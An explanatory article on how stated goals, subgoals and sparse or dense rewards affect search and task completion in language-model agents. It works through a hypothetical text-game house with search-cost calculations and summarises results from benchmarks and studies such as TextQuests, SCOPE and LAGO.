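# Stated subgoals and sparse rewards in language-model agents: how they affect search and task completion

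## What do goal, subgoal and reward mean for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that acts in an environment over many steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment may be a code repository, a web shop, an operating system or a game. Whoever sets the task can state the goal and the steps that lead to it, only the goal, or neither. If they state neither, the agent has to find out what counts as success. They can also give feedback after every step or only at the end.

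The choice of goal, subgoals and rewards affects how much an agent has to search, meaning how many things it must try before one works. Researchers discuss these choices using two vocabularies, one from reinforcement learning and one from work on language-model agents, that don't match well. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, can define a goal without words, while language-model agents usually receive their goals in sentences. Much of the confusion about subgoals and sparse rewards comes from using a word from one vocabulary in the other.

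### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

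The harness is the software that feeds the model its observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness's influence is clearest in how it handles memory during long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to condense the record as it grows, and an agent may repeat a failed attempt because the summary left it out.

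Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote an early version of the loop in symbols. At step *t*, the agent's context is everything it has observed and done so far, *c_t* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o_{t−1}*, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*). It picks its next action *a_t* according to a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), a rule that gives each possible action a probability in that context. They added a step in which the model can write thoughts, which lengthen the context but don't change the environment, so they produce no new observation. One full turn of the loop is therefore observation, reasoning, action and new observation. In most of their experiments, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stayed fixed, and the agent kept what it learned during a task only in its context.

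Thoughts and actions are also counted differently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a report on a benchmark of small puzzle games, counts only commands that affect the environment, not reasoning. Action efficiency is how few actions an agent needs in an environment that is new to it, usually compared with people. The count includes both exploration, or acting to gain information, and carrying out a plan the agent already has. Exploration informs the agent's world model, which is its working account of how the environment behaves and what counts as success.

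The basic loop stops when the model writes its closing message, without checking whether the message is true or the task is done.

### Goals, subgoals and milestones

The final goal of a task is the outcome that counts as success. The win condition is the exact state of the environment that ends a task or level in success. In an example from Anthropic, an agent finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked". The final goal is a booked flight, and the test is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

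A goal in a prompt is often vaguer than the win condition behind it, so an agent can fail without doing anything wrong. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the test looked for the script at one particular path. Anthropic treats this as a fault in the task and holds that the description should make clear everything the test checks. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately withholds the win condition because finding it is part of what the benchmark measures.

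Here, "goal" refers to the task. Whether the agent itself has a goal is a harder question because, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent that keeps failing may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

In their experiment, an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal square. In one variant, a locked door blocks the way and the agent must fetch a key. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key where it was. With the door in place, the key is a subgoal, an intermediate state worth reaching on the way to the final goal. Without the door, the agent doesn't need the key, though it looks just as worth fetching. This implies that whether an object is a subgoal depends on what stands between the agent and the goal, rather than on the object itself.

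A milestone is a subgoal whose completion a program can check. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks in isolated computer environments, defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. It recommends splitting long tasks into steps to define milestones, each with its own instruction and test. In the worked example in Harbor's *Multi-step Tasks*, an agent scaffolds a piece of software, then implements it, then documents it. The task's author can set a minimum score for a step, and the attempt ends if the agent scores below it. Many subgoals are not milestones, such as "understand why the program crashes", which is a reasonable subgoal for a programmer but has no test script.

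One complete attempt at a task, from start to end, is a rollout. Anthropic and Harbor both call it a trial.

### Prompt, observation and training reward

In textbook reinforcement learning the environment answers each action with two things, a new state and a number. The number is the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook that contains the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the resulting sequence as *S*₀, *A*₀, *R*₁, *S*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, and so on, and in the simplest case they define the return from step *t* as the sum of the rewards still to come:

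*G_t* = *R_{t+1}* + *R_{t+2}* + … + *R_T*

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected return. This is based on the reward hypothesis, the idea that all people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On this view, a goal and a reward are the same thing.

A language-model agent's goal and its reward are separate. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model starts each episode with a first observation and a goal *g*, written in ordinary language. It receives a reward *r_T* only at the end of the episode, and only if it succeeds. Different people can write the goal and define the reward, and the reward can fail to match the goal as written.

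Information about success can reach a language-model agent in three ways. The prompt contains what the task's author wrote about the goal before the task began. Observations are what the environment returns during the task, such as a file listing, an error message or an on-screen score. The training reward is the number that a training algorithm uses to update the model's weights.

Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide for people who train models on Harbor tasks, shows the sequence in a few lines of code. A reset starts the environment and returns the task's instruction, which states the goal. Tool calls return text while the agent works. After the rollout, a verifier runs once and produces the reward, a number for the trainer. The model has no access to that number during the attempt, so the reward can change its behavior only in later rollouts.

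A score on the screen is an observation, even if people call it a reward. It can change the agent's next action, but it does not change the model's weights. There is normally no training reward when someone uses a finished model.

A sparse reward is a success signal that comes rarely, often only at the end of a task, while a dense reward comes at many steps and reflects partial progress. The term "sparse reward" applies both at run time, when the agent sees few signs of whether it is on the right track, and in training, when the algorithm has few informative numbers to learn from. These problems are similar, but a remedy for one does not necessarily help with the other. For example, a hint in the prompt helps training only if it makes some rollouts succeed that would otherwise have failed.

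Text-based games show where dense rewards come from. They normally pay out at the end of a quest, according to *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021), and a designer can substitute more immediate rewards during training by using the known winning solution. The catch is in the word "known": somebody must already have solved the game. Adding extra rewards to guide learning towards the final goal is called reward shaping. (Sutton and Barto keep "shaping" for an older idea from animal training, in which the trainer starts with rewards that are easy to earn and moves by degrees to the real task.)

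The prompt can include a subgoal such as "find the key", the environment can print a message when the agent picks up the key, or the training reward can give partial credit for doing so. The agent can also write the subgoal itself in a thought, and Yao and colleagues list breaking a goal into parts among the uses of thoughts.

Whether a subgoal is put in the prompt or the reward matters when the subgoal is a poor one. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals at all. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the designer wants, and knowledge about how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial behaviour. Unlike their agents, a language-model agent has a prompt, which is an obvious place for that knowledge. The agent can, at least in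 principle, ignore a bad hint when its observations contradict it, whereas training on a bad reward reinforces the bad behaviour.

### One house, four conditions

Suppose an agent is playing a text game that starts at the front door of a house. At each step it chooses among four actions, only one of which is right. Twelve right actions in a row open a chest, which wins the game. The agent picks up a lantern after the fourth right action and a key after the eighth. A wrong action leads to another ordinary room with no error message, and that attempt can no longer succeed. The agent can restart from the front door any number of times. The house always responds to the same actions in the same way, so a sequence that worked once will work again.

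TextWorld, a toolkit for generating text games, includes a real game much like this, set in a typical house, where the player has to find the right food item and cook it. TextWorld's manual page *A Simple Game* explains that whoever generates the game chooses separately whether rewards are dense, balanced or sparse, and whether the description of the objective is detailed, brief or absent. Of the nine possible combinations, four are the most relevant to the question of subgoals.

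| Condition | What the prompt contains | What the agent sees after action 4 | What the agent sees after action 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and subgoals stated | "Open the chest. Find the lantern first, then the key." | A lantern, the first item on its list | An open chest, as the prompt asked |
| Only the goal stated | "Open the chest." | A lantern, with nothing to mark it as progress | An open chest, as the prompt asked |
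| No goal, but a score | The available actions | A lantern, and the score goes from 0 to 1 | An open chest, and the score goes from 2 to 3 |
| Neither goal nor score | The available actions | A lantern | An open chest, and the game stops |

Every row has the same house, the same twelve actions and the same lantern in the text, but what the agent can infer from the lantern varies. With the subgoals in its prompt, the agent can tell after four actions that they were right, so it can keep them and search only for the rest. An agent that had only the goal and chose blindly could not tell whether its actions were right until the twelfth, so its search would be enormously longer.

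But a language model can guess a subgoal that the prompt leaves out. Keys and chests appear together in many stories, so a capable model that reads "open the chest" may well decide in its first thought to look for a key. It would have much less to go on if the objects were called a "blicket" and a "dax". How much it helps to state the subgoals therefore depends on how well the model can guess them, which we can't calculate from the house alone.

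Suppose an agent sees a score but isn't told the goal. It learns that it has completed a subgoal only when the score rises, without being told what the subgoal was. It can't set out to find the lantern, but once it has the lantern, it knows that something went right. The score helps in this way only if it rises before the task is finished. If it stayed at zero until the chest opened, it would not shorten the agent's first search.

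An agent given neither a goal nor a score has to discover that its task is to open the chest. It might open the chest, see the game stop and still be unable to tell whether it had won or died. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this condition, because its official prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but no description of what counts as winning.

The table leaves out the training reward because the trainer chooses it separately under each condition. A trainer can list the subgoals in the prompt and reward only the chest, or reward the lantern and the key in a house whose prompt mentions neither. Suppose the house were a Harbor task with three steps, each worth 1, and no minimum score. Harbor's default rule averages the steps, so a rollout that reached the key but missed the chest would score two thirds. Harbor also offers a rule that counts only the final step, and under that rule the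 same rollout would score zero.

Search is the bottleneck in a task when the agent can perform the right actions but doesn't know which they are. In the house, search is the only difficulty, since the agent picks every action from a menu. Other tasks are hard to carry out even when the agent knows what needs doing. For example, an agent may know that it has to make a program run twice as fast, and know which function is slow, but still fail to speed it up. The claim to be tested is that explicit subgoals reduce the number of actions or rollouts needed to solve an environment, most of all when search is the bottleneck.

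## Why is search so costly when only the end result is rewarded?

In the house, an agent that picks its actions at random has a one in four chance of being right at each step. If it can't tell whether it is on track until the chest opens, it has to get all twelve actions right in a single attempt. The chance of that is (1/4)¹², or 1 in 16,777,216. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the agent can expect to make about 16.8 million attempts. An agent that never repeated a sequence would still need about half as many, or 8.4 million.

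Now suppose the agent recognises the lantern and the key as progress. It tries sequences of four actions until one leads to the lantern, which takes 4⁴ = 256 attempts on average. It keeps those four actions and searches for the next four, then the last four. That makes 3 × 256 = 768 attempts, about 22,000 times fewer than when only the end result is rewarded. Because the agent keeps the actions that worked, the attempts for the three stages are added rather than multiplied.

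However, attempts get longer as the agent progresses. Each time it fails to find the key, it starts again at the front door and has to repeat the route to the lantern before it can try anything new. An attempt takes 4 actions when the agent is looking for the lantern, 8 for the key and 12 for the chest. The total is 256 × (4 + 8 + 12) = 6,144 actions, compared with about 201 million without milestones. If the agent could save the game at each milestone and reload it, it would need only 3,072.

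In general, if the agent has *b* choices at each step and must get *d* actions right in a row, blind search takes about *b^d* attempts. With *k* evenly spaced milestones, counting the final goal as one, it takes *k* · *b^(d/k)*. For the house, with four choices and twelve actions, the formula gives:

| Milestones, including the chest | Actions from one to the next | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
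| 1 | 12 | 16,777,216 |
| 2 | 6 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 4 | 768 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 |
| 6 | 2 | 96 |
| 12 | 1 | 48 |

A single milestone halfway accounts for most of the reduction in search, while going from six milestones to twelve only halves the number of attempts. Spacing also matters. If the lantern and the key came after the first and second actions, the agent would need 4 + 4 + 4¹⁰ attempts, which is still more than a million. The number of attempts depends mainly on the longest gap, so easy early subgoals help little when the hard part comes after them.

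If the gaps stay the same length as tasks get longer, the amount of search grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, which studies planning programs that divide a problem into levels, proves a similar reduction from exponential to linear under stated assumptions.

### What the saving depends on

The figure of 768 holds only if the agent can recognise milestones, reach them in order without making the remaining ones unreachable, and return to a milestone after a failure.

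If the agent picks up the lantern without realising that it matters, it has no reason to keep the four actions that led there, and the expected number of attempts goes back to 16.8 million. Mistaking something else for a milestone can be worse. If the agent mistook an ordinary candle in the wrong room for the lantern, it would keep a route that can never lead to the chest.

Ordering subgoals is difficult when reaching one undoes another. Solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, requires breaking up finished parts along the way, so an agent that never undid a completed subgoal would get stuck. Many problems do have a workable order that takes little computation to find. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that many standard planning problems are easy when the goal is a single fact. For goals with several facts, they used the same blind search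 both to order the subgoals and to reach each one.

The agent can escape most dead ends in the house by restarting, but a dead end past a milestone is harder to deal with. Suppose a wrong turn leads to a second, identical lantern in a part of the house with no key. The agent would save its route to that lantern and search on from there in vain. Even after 1,000 failures, it couldn't be sure it had the wrong lantern, because an agent with the right one would have a 2% chance of failing that many times. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes the condition that rules this out in planning. If the problem has a solution, every outline plan must be one that can be filled in without changing the outline.

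Getting back to a milestone is easy in the house because the same actions always have the same results. If each action worked only 90% of the time, replaying the eight actions to the key would succeed on 43% of attempts, and the search for the chest would take more than twice as long. If the agent had only one attempt, it could never return to the lantern and would lose the entire saving in search time. The same problem arises for a robot near a staircase, one of the traps discussed in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000), and for a coding agent that has deleted the only copy of a file.

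*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the value of keeping partial progress with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger unit, and combines ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption while adding each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch, even though both men know exactly how to build one. Keeping partial progress likewise helps an agent that knows what to do but sometimes makes mistakes.

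### Exponential and polynomial search

The house is also a worst case because every wrong turn leads to a new room. In many real environments, thousands of action sequences lead to the same few states. Whether an agent can take advantage of this depends on what it remembers, and in reinforcement learning, what it remembers depends partly on the reward.

Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In his setting, all the estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward. The estimates therefore stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, and until then it wanders at random.

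Whitehead calculated how long the wandering takes in a simplified class of environments where every action can be undone. If random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected time grows exponentially with the depth of the environment, meaning the greatest distance from the goal. When 55% of the actions that change the distance lead away, each extra step of depth multiplies the time by about 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so fifty extra steps multiply it more than 20,000-fold. Whitehead thought many interesting problems were likely to be like this. Someone who fits engine parts together at random, for example, is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than helpful.

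He then added a critic, which watches the agent and sometimes tells it whether its last action was a good one. With a critic, the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states. Occasional feedback is enough, since halving its frequency only doubles the bound. But the feedback comes after the agent has moved to another state, where the advice may not apply. If the agent can also undo its mistakes or start again, the search time depends only on the length of the solution, however large the environment is.

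Whitehead's bound gives 84 actions for the house. At each of the twelve steps, the agent needs four tries on average and must undo three of them, which makes seven actions per step. This requires a competent critic, because poor feedback biases the agent towards the wrong actions.

A critic has to know at least part of the solution. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that Q-learning can avoid exponential search without a critic if the agent loses a point for every action. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) explains why. Under Whitehead's rewards, an action that the agent has tried without success keeps its value of zero, so the agent can't distinguish it from one it has never tried. With a penalty, an action's value drops as soon as the agent uses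 it, and the agent turns to actions it has used less. Optimistic starting values have the same effect because every action starts with the value of the full reward, and the agent lowers these values as it explores. In either case, the number of actions needed to reach the goal grows no faster than the cube of the number of states.

The penalty is the same for every action, so the agent can't use it to locate the goal. It only gives the agent a crude memory of what it has tried. Some of the extra searching that people attribute to sparse rewards therefore happens because the agent forgets its failures. A language-model agent can remember them without a penalty because they stay in its context, at least until the harness condenses that context.

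Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, showed that no method that starts without knowledge of the environment can improve on cubic growth in every environment, even if it keeps a map of what it has explored. Such a map does help in some environments. In one with 51 states, Q-learning may need 7,800 actions or more to find the goal, while an agent that keeps a map never needs more than 1,049.

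These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that actions have predictable effects. They also measure search by the number of states, so they help little when there are too many. If every sequence of actions in the house led to a different room, there would be more than 22 million rooms, and mapping them would be no faster than guessing.

### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

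In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. Researchers had mostly tackled it with curiosity bonuses, extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, and the best of these methods averaged around 11,500 points. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suspected two causes for the poor results. An agent could use up the bonuses in one area, leave, and forget how to return to a promising spot it hadn't finished exploring. Or it could try to return but fail because the algorithm kept adding random actions along the way.

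The algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached and the route to each. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without random variation, and explores from there. It then adds anything new to the archive and repeats. The exploration consisted of random button presses, with no neural network. A second phase trained a network on the best routes, so that it could play when the game's timing varied.

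The network averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for expert human players. The comparison with earlier algorithms is somewhat uneven, because most of them trained with randomness throughout, while Go-Explore explored a version of the game that always responded in the same way. Go-Explore could also save and reload the game instead of replaying each route, which cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. In the house, reloading would only halve the number of steps, because the routes are so short.

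Go-Explore doesn't need to identify milestones because it treats every state that looks new as worth returning to, though this requires a large archive. The important choice is then how to define a new state. In the basic version, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each image of the game to 11 by 8 pixels and treated images that still differed as different states. When they instead described a state by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held, the average score rose to 666,474. The algorithm still had no list of subgoals, but the researchers had built in the knowledge that keys matter.

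### What a language model already knows

A language model chooses better than a blind agent. Suppose it picks the right action with probability 0.7 at every step in the house. It then gets all twelve right on 1.4% of attempts and needs about 72 attempts on average. If it can keep its progress when it reaches the lantern and the key, it needs about 12.5. Milestones therefore reduce the number of attempts by a factor of 6, compared with 22,000 for the blind agent. At a probability of 0.95, the model would open the chest in fewer than two attempts on average without any milestones, so adding them would help very little.

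Subgoals matter less as an agent gets better at a given task, but more as tasks get longer. Over 60 actions, an agent that gets each action right 70% of the time would need about 2 billion attempts without milestones, and about 62 with a milestone after every fourth action. Even an agent that is right 95% of the time would need about 470 attempts at a task of 120 actions without milestones. This matters in practice because people give better agents longer tasks.

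Unfamiliar tasks have a similar effect because they lower the agent's accuracy. If the lantern, key and chest had invented names and accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent would need 4,096 attempts without milestones and 48 with them.

Whitehead also considered having a designer give the learner prior knowledge, in the form of a rough controller whose mistakes would be corrected by trial and error. He noted that somebody has to know the task beforehand, and that the controller is less useful when the environment changes. Training on huge amounts of text largely removes the first drawback, since a language model's training covers keys and chests without anyone having prepared it for this house. But prior knowledge is still less useful when the environment changes.

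The calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance of picking the right action at every step, which is an important oversimplification because a real model may be nearly certain of something false. Suppose the model picks the right action 70% of the time at each of the first eleven steps, but only 1% of the time at the last. It would then need about 5,000 attempts, or about 300 with the two milestones. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer, while one that makes the same mistake every time would never finish.

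The calculation also counts only what the agent gains from recognising progress after making it. A stated subgoal such as "find the lantern first" may make the agent more likely to choose the right action in the first place. If it raised that probability from 0.7 to 0.8, the 12.5 attempts would fall to about 7.

### Searching for the goal itself

Being told the goal makes no difference to an agent that acts at random. It will open the chest after 16.8 million attempts on average whether or not it knows the goal, as long as the game signals the win. A stated goal helps only an agent that knows enough to use it, for example to infer that a key would be useful.

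If an agent with that knowledge doesn't know the win condition, it must also search for what counts as success. Suppose the house offers ten plausible goals, such as opening the chest, lighting the fire or leaving by the back door, but only one wins. If the agent needs 72 attempts to reach each goal and tries them one at a time, it will win on average after reaching 5.5 goals, which takes about 400 attempts. Observations that rule out several goals at once would avoid many of these attempts. If each observation eliminated half of the remaining goals, three or four would be enough to identify the winning one.

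The list of hypotheses can also be far longer than ten. If the house had ten switches, and each might need to be on, need to be off, or not matter, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible win conditions. The evidence is often ambiguous too, because an agent that hasn't won may have the wrong goal or may have made a mistake in pursuing the right one.

An agent can skip the hypotheses and search the environment directly. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tried this in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, using six games from an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 where the only feedback was the completion of a level. Their program had no language model and no representation of a goal. It kept a map of the screens it had reached and the actions it had tried on each, and went to the nearest screen with an untested action.

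One of the games had only four actions, but in the other five the player could click on any of 4,096 pixels. Finding two correct clicks in a row by chance is as hard as finding all twelve actions in the house, since 4,096² = 4¹². The program therefore divided the screen into objects and first clicked on those that looked most like buttons. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19 levels, while an agent that acted at random solved 9. In longer runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels.

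Rudakov and colleagues had results from a language-model agent for three games. That agent, built on GPT-4.1, solved 5 levels across those games, while the random agent solved 6. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The mapping program did well while the number of possible screens was manageable, but it got stuck on later levels of two of the games, where there were too many screens to try everything.

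## How much do stated subgoals help, and how exact must they be?

In the house example, milestones reduced searching far more for a blind agent than for a model that usually picked the right action. Real agents are harder to predict because they misread hints, forget what they have done and fail at steps they understand. Researchers measure how much subgoals help these agents by keeping the task the same and changing what the agent knows about the steps. They have tested both frontier language models and much smaller systems, where it is easier to vary one property of the subgoals at a time.

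### Text adventures with and without hints

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models play 25 text adventures that Infocom developed in the 1980s, including *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player types commands in plain English and reads what happens. Finishing a game can take a person more than 30 hours and requires hundreds of precise commands.

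Each model played once with the official hint booklets in its prompt and once without them. Both prompts named the game and stated the goal of finishing it. They also included the text of the documents that came in the box, because some puzzles depend on them. An attempt ended after 500 commands if the model hadn't finished. Phan and colleagues marked checkpoints on the way to finishing each game and measured progress as the share of checkpoints the model reached, averaged over the 25 games.

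| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished without hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |

None of the 22 models tested finished a game without hints. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the scores measure how much the hints helped in 2025, not what agents can do now.

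The hint booklets added 32 points to GPT-5's progress and only 1 point to Claude Haiku 3.5's. A model gains from hints only if it can use them and would not have finished the game anyway. The best models of 2025 could use the booklets but were far from finishing the games without them. This result therefore need not conflict with the one for the house, where milestones mattered less to a better agent.

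Allowing more commands helped much less than the hints did. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue to 800 commands without hints, its progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%.

Even with the hints, GPT-5 left 20 of the 25 games unfinished. Some of the models' failures had little to do with search, and a list of subgoals doesn't fix them. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions still in their context. In *Zork I*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. As the record of a game grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat old actions than to make new plans.

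The software saved the game after every command, so the models could also return to any earlier point. This made a difference of more than 10% to the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for the weaker Grok 3 mini. As in the house, progress helps an agent more when the agent can return to it after a mistake.

The exact size of the gap between the two conditions is uncertain. Each model had one run per condition, so luck may have affected individual scores. Solutions to these games have also circulated for decades, and the models' training data may have included some of them. If so, the attempts without booklets weren't entirely free of hints, and the true gap is wider.

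Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of problems from hacking competitions, has a similar pair of conditions. The agent either receives the whole problem, which it solves by finding a hidden string called the flag, or works through a list of subtasks that lead to the flag. The scores are easy to misread because only the subtask score gives credit for partial progress. An agent that solves four out of five subtasks but never finds the flag gets a subtask score of 80% for that problem, while an unguided agent that gets equally far scores zero. To find out whether the subtasks helped, one has to compare how many flags the agent finds with and without them.

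### Precise, vague, missing and wrong subgoals

A hint booklet mixes many kinds of hints, so its effect doesn't show how exact a subgoal has to be. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) studied this question with a far smaller agent, a pair of neural networks with 11 million parameters in total. The agent plays TextCraft, a simplified text version of Minecraft. Each task names an item to make and lists the available recipes, many of which are irrelevant. The agent collects raw materials and crafts intermediate items to make the target, and it receives a reward only when it succeeds.

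One network, the manager, proposes a subgoal such as "one red dye". The other, the employee, chooses actions until it reaches the subgoal or runs out of steps, then hands control back to the manager. Both first learn to imitate example solutions and then improve by trial and error in a simulation.

Lu and colleagues got the initial subgoals by consulting GPT-5 only once, before training. They showed it 50 example solutions and asked for a program that would divide any solution into subgoals that serve as milestones, with a way to check whether the agent has reached each one. The manager learns from these divided examples, and in the test it must propose subgoals for new tasks by itself.

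GPT-5's subgoals are somewhat inexact. A birch trapdoor takes six planks and one log yields four, but the subgoals are one log, then six planks, then the trapdoor. An agent that collects just one log therefore has to go back for another. For comparison, Lu and colleagues wrote a more precise set by hand, in which each subgoal lists everything the agent should be holding after crafting an item.

| Subgoals the agent learned from | Tasks completed |
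|---|---|
| Precise, written by hand | 58% |
| Less exact, from GPT-5's program | 56% |
| None | 28% |
| From GPT-5's program, with 25% of item names replaced | 9% |
| From GPT-5's program, with all item names replaced | 2% |

Either set of correct subgoals doubled the agent's success rate, bringing it level with a much larger system built on GPT-4o, which divided up the tasks itself and completed 58% of them. With 1,000 test tasks, the two-point difference between the precise and the less exact subgoals could easily be chance.

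Lu and colleagues then made GPT-5's subgoals vaguer by removing the quantities, so that a single plank counted as much as six. Success declined as the subgoals lost detail. Some vagueness does little harm, but if the agent can satisfy a subgoal without having what it needs for the next step, reaching that subgoal is no longer a reliable sign of progress.

Wrong subgoals reduced task completion far more. Lu and colleagues replaced some item names with the names of other items and kept the same replacements throughout training and testing. The agent might learn, for example, to collect string for a task that needed planks. With a quarter of the names replaced, it completed 9% of tasks, about a third as many as the agent with no subgoals.

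This result is worse than the number of wrong subgoals would suggest. If a task has four subgoals that each name one item, and a quarter of the names are wrong, all four subgoals are right about 32% of the time. An agent that succeeded at its usual rate of 56% when all four were right, and failed otherwise, would complete about 18% of tasks. The real agent completed half as many. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that training on wrong subgoals also made the agent worse at tasks where its subgoals were right.

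However, this agent had little ability to notice a wrong subgoal. Nearly everything it knew about crafting came from the same examples, and it lacked the general knowledge that trapdoors don't contain string. A large language model could spot such a mistake in its prompt. The fall from 56% to 9% therefore shows the effect of training an agent on bad subgoals, and probably overstates the harm of giving a capable model bad advice.

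Correct subgoals can also fail if the agent can't depart from them. In another test, Lu and colleagues took away the manager and gave the employee a fixed list of precise subgoals from a known solution to each task. The employee completed only 24% of tasks, slightly fewer than the agent without subgoals. It sometimes missed a subgoal or collected the wrong materials, and the list had no steps for recovering. A trained manager handled this better because it had learned to propose subgoals that the employee could reach.

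### How many subgoals are enough?

The first few milestones should bring most of the saving, according to the formula for blind search. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of subgoals for a planner called LAGO. LAGO takes instructions in English, such as "reach the left of the dragon", but it isn't a language-model agent. It has learned to predict how each action will change its surroundings. Before it moves, it predicts the results of many ten-action sequences and chooses one whose predicted results come close to its subgoals.

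The subgoals are also predictions. The planner uses the instruction and the current view to predict the state of the scene at evenly spaced points on the way to the goal, which it learned to do from 10,000 expert demonstrations. A single subgoal is the predicted final scene, and using two adds the predicted scene from halfway.

Barbeau and colleagues tested the planner in Kingdom, a grid world with walls and water, where a single step into the water ends the attempt. The layout changes every time, so the planner can't memorise a route. On tasks where the goal was ten steps away, it had these success rates:

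| Number of subgoals, including the final scene | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 84% |

The gain levels off at five subgoals, or one for every two steps. The scores for five or more subgoals each have a margin of error of more than ten points, so ten subgoals may be no better than five.

The planner never succeeded with only the final scene as its goal, partly because there are so many possible routes. In a grid with four possible moves, there are about a million sequences of ten moves, and the planner samples 3,000 each time it plans. It concentrates on the most promising sequences, but that only works if some look better than others. When the goal is far away, most look about equally good, and walls and water can make a move towards the goal a mistake.

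Fewer subgoals are enough when the route is simple. In TwoRoom, where the agent has to get through one doorway, adding a second subgoal raised success from zero to about 92%, and adding a third raised it to 98%.

Barbeau and colleagues tested how much inaccurate predictions reduced the planner's performance by replacing its subgoals with perfect ones, taken from the true shortest route and updated before every move. They used five subgoals in each case.

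| Distance to the goal in Kingdom | Success with predicted subgoals | Success with perfect subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 97% | 100% |
| 10 steps | 84% | 98% |
| 14 steps | 39% | 76% |
| 18 steps | 8% | 39% |

Inaccuracy in the subgoals lowered the success rate slightly on short routes and greatly on long ones. But even with perfect subgoals, the planner rarely succeeded on long routes. One likely reason is that the subgoals were too far apart, since five subgoals over eighteen steps are almost four steps apart. On the ten-step routes, three subgoals left gaps nearly as wide, and the planner succeeded about as rarely.

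DINO-WM, an earlier planner that aims for a picture of the goal, succeeded on 10% of the ten-step tasks by itself and on 88% with perfect subgoals. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because adding subgoals required Barbeau and colleagues to change how the planner scored its plans. However, the planner used the same model of how its actions work in both cases.

The planner also did better when its plans did not have to follow subgoals closely. Under the loose settings, a plan scores well if it passes near each subgoal at some point. Stricter settings pull every step towards every subgoal at once, which favours straight lines. Success in Kingdom was 80% at one of the loose settings and zero at the strictest, because good routes there bend around obstacles.

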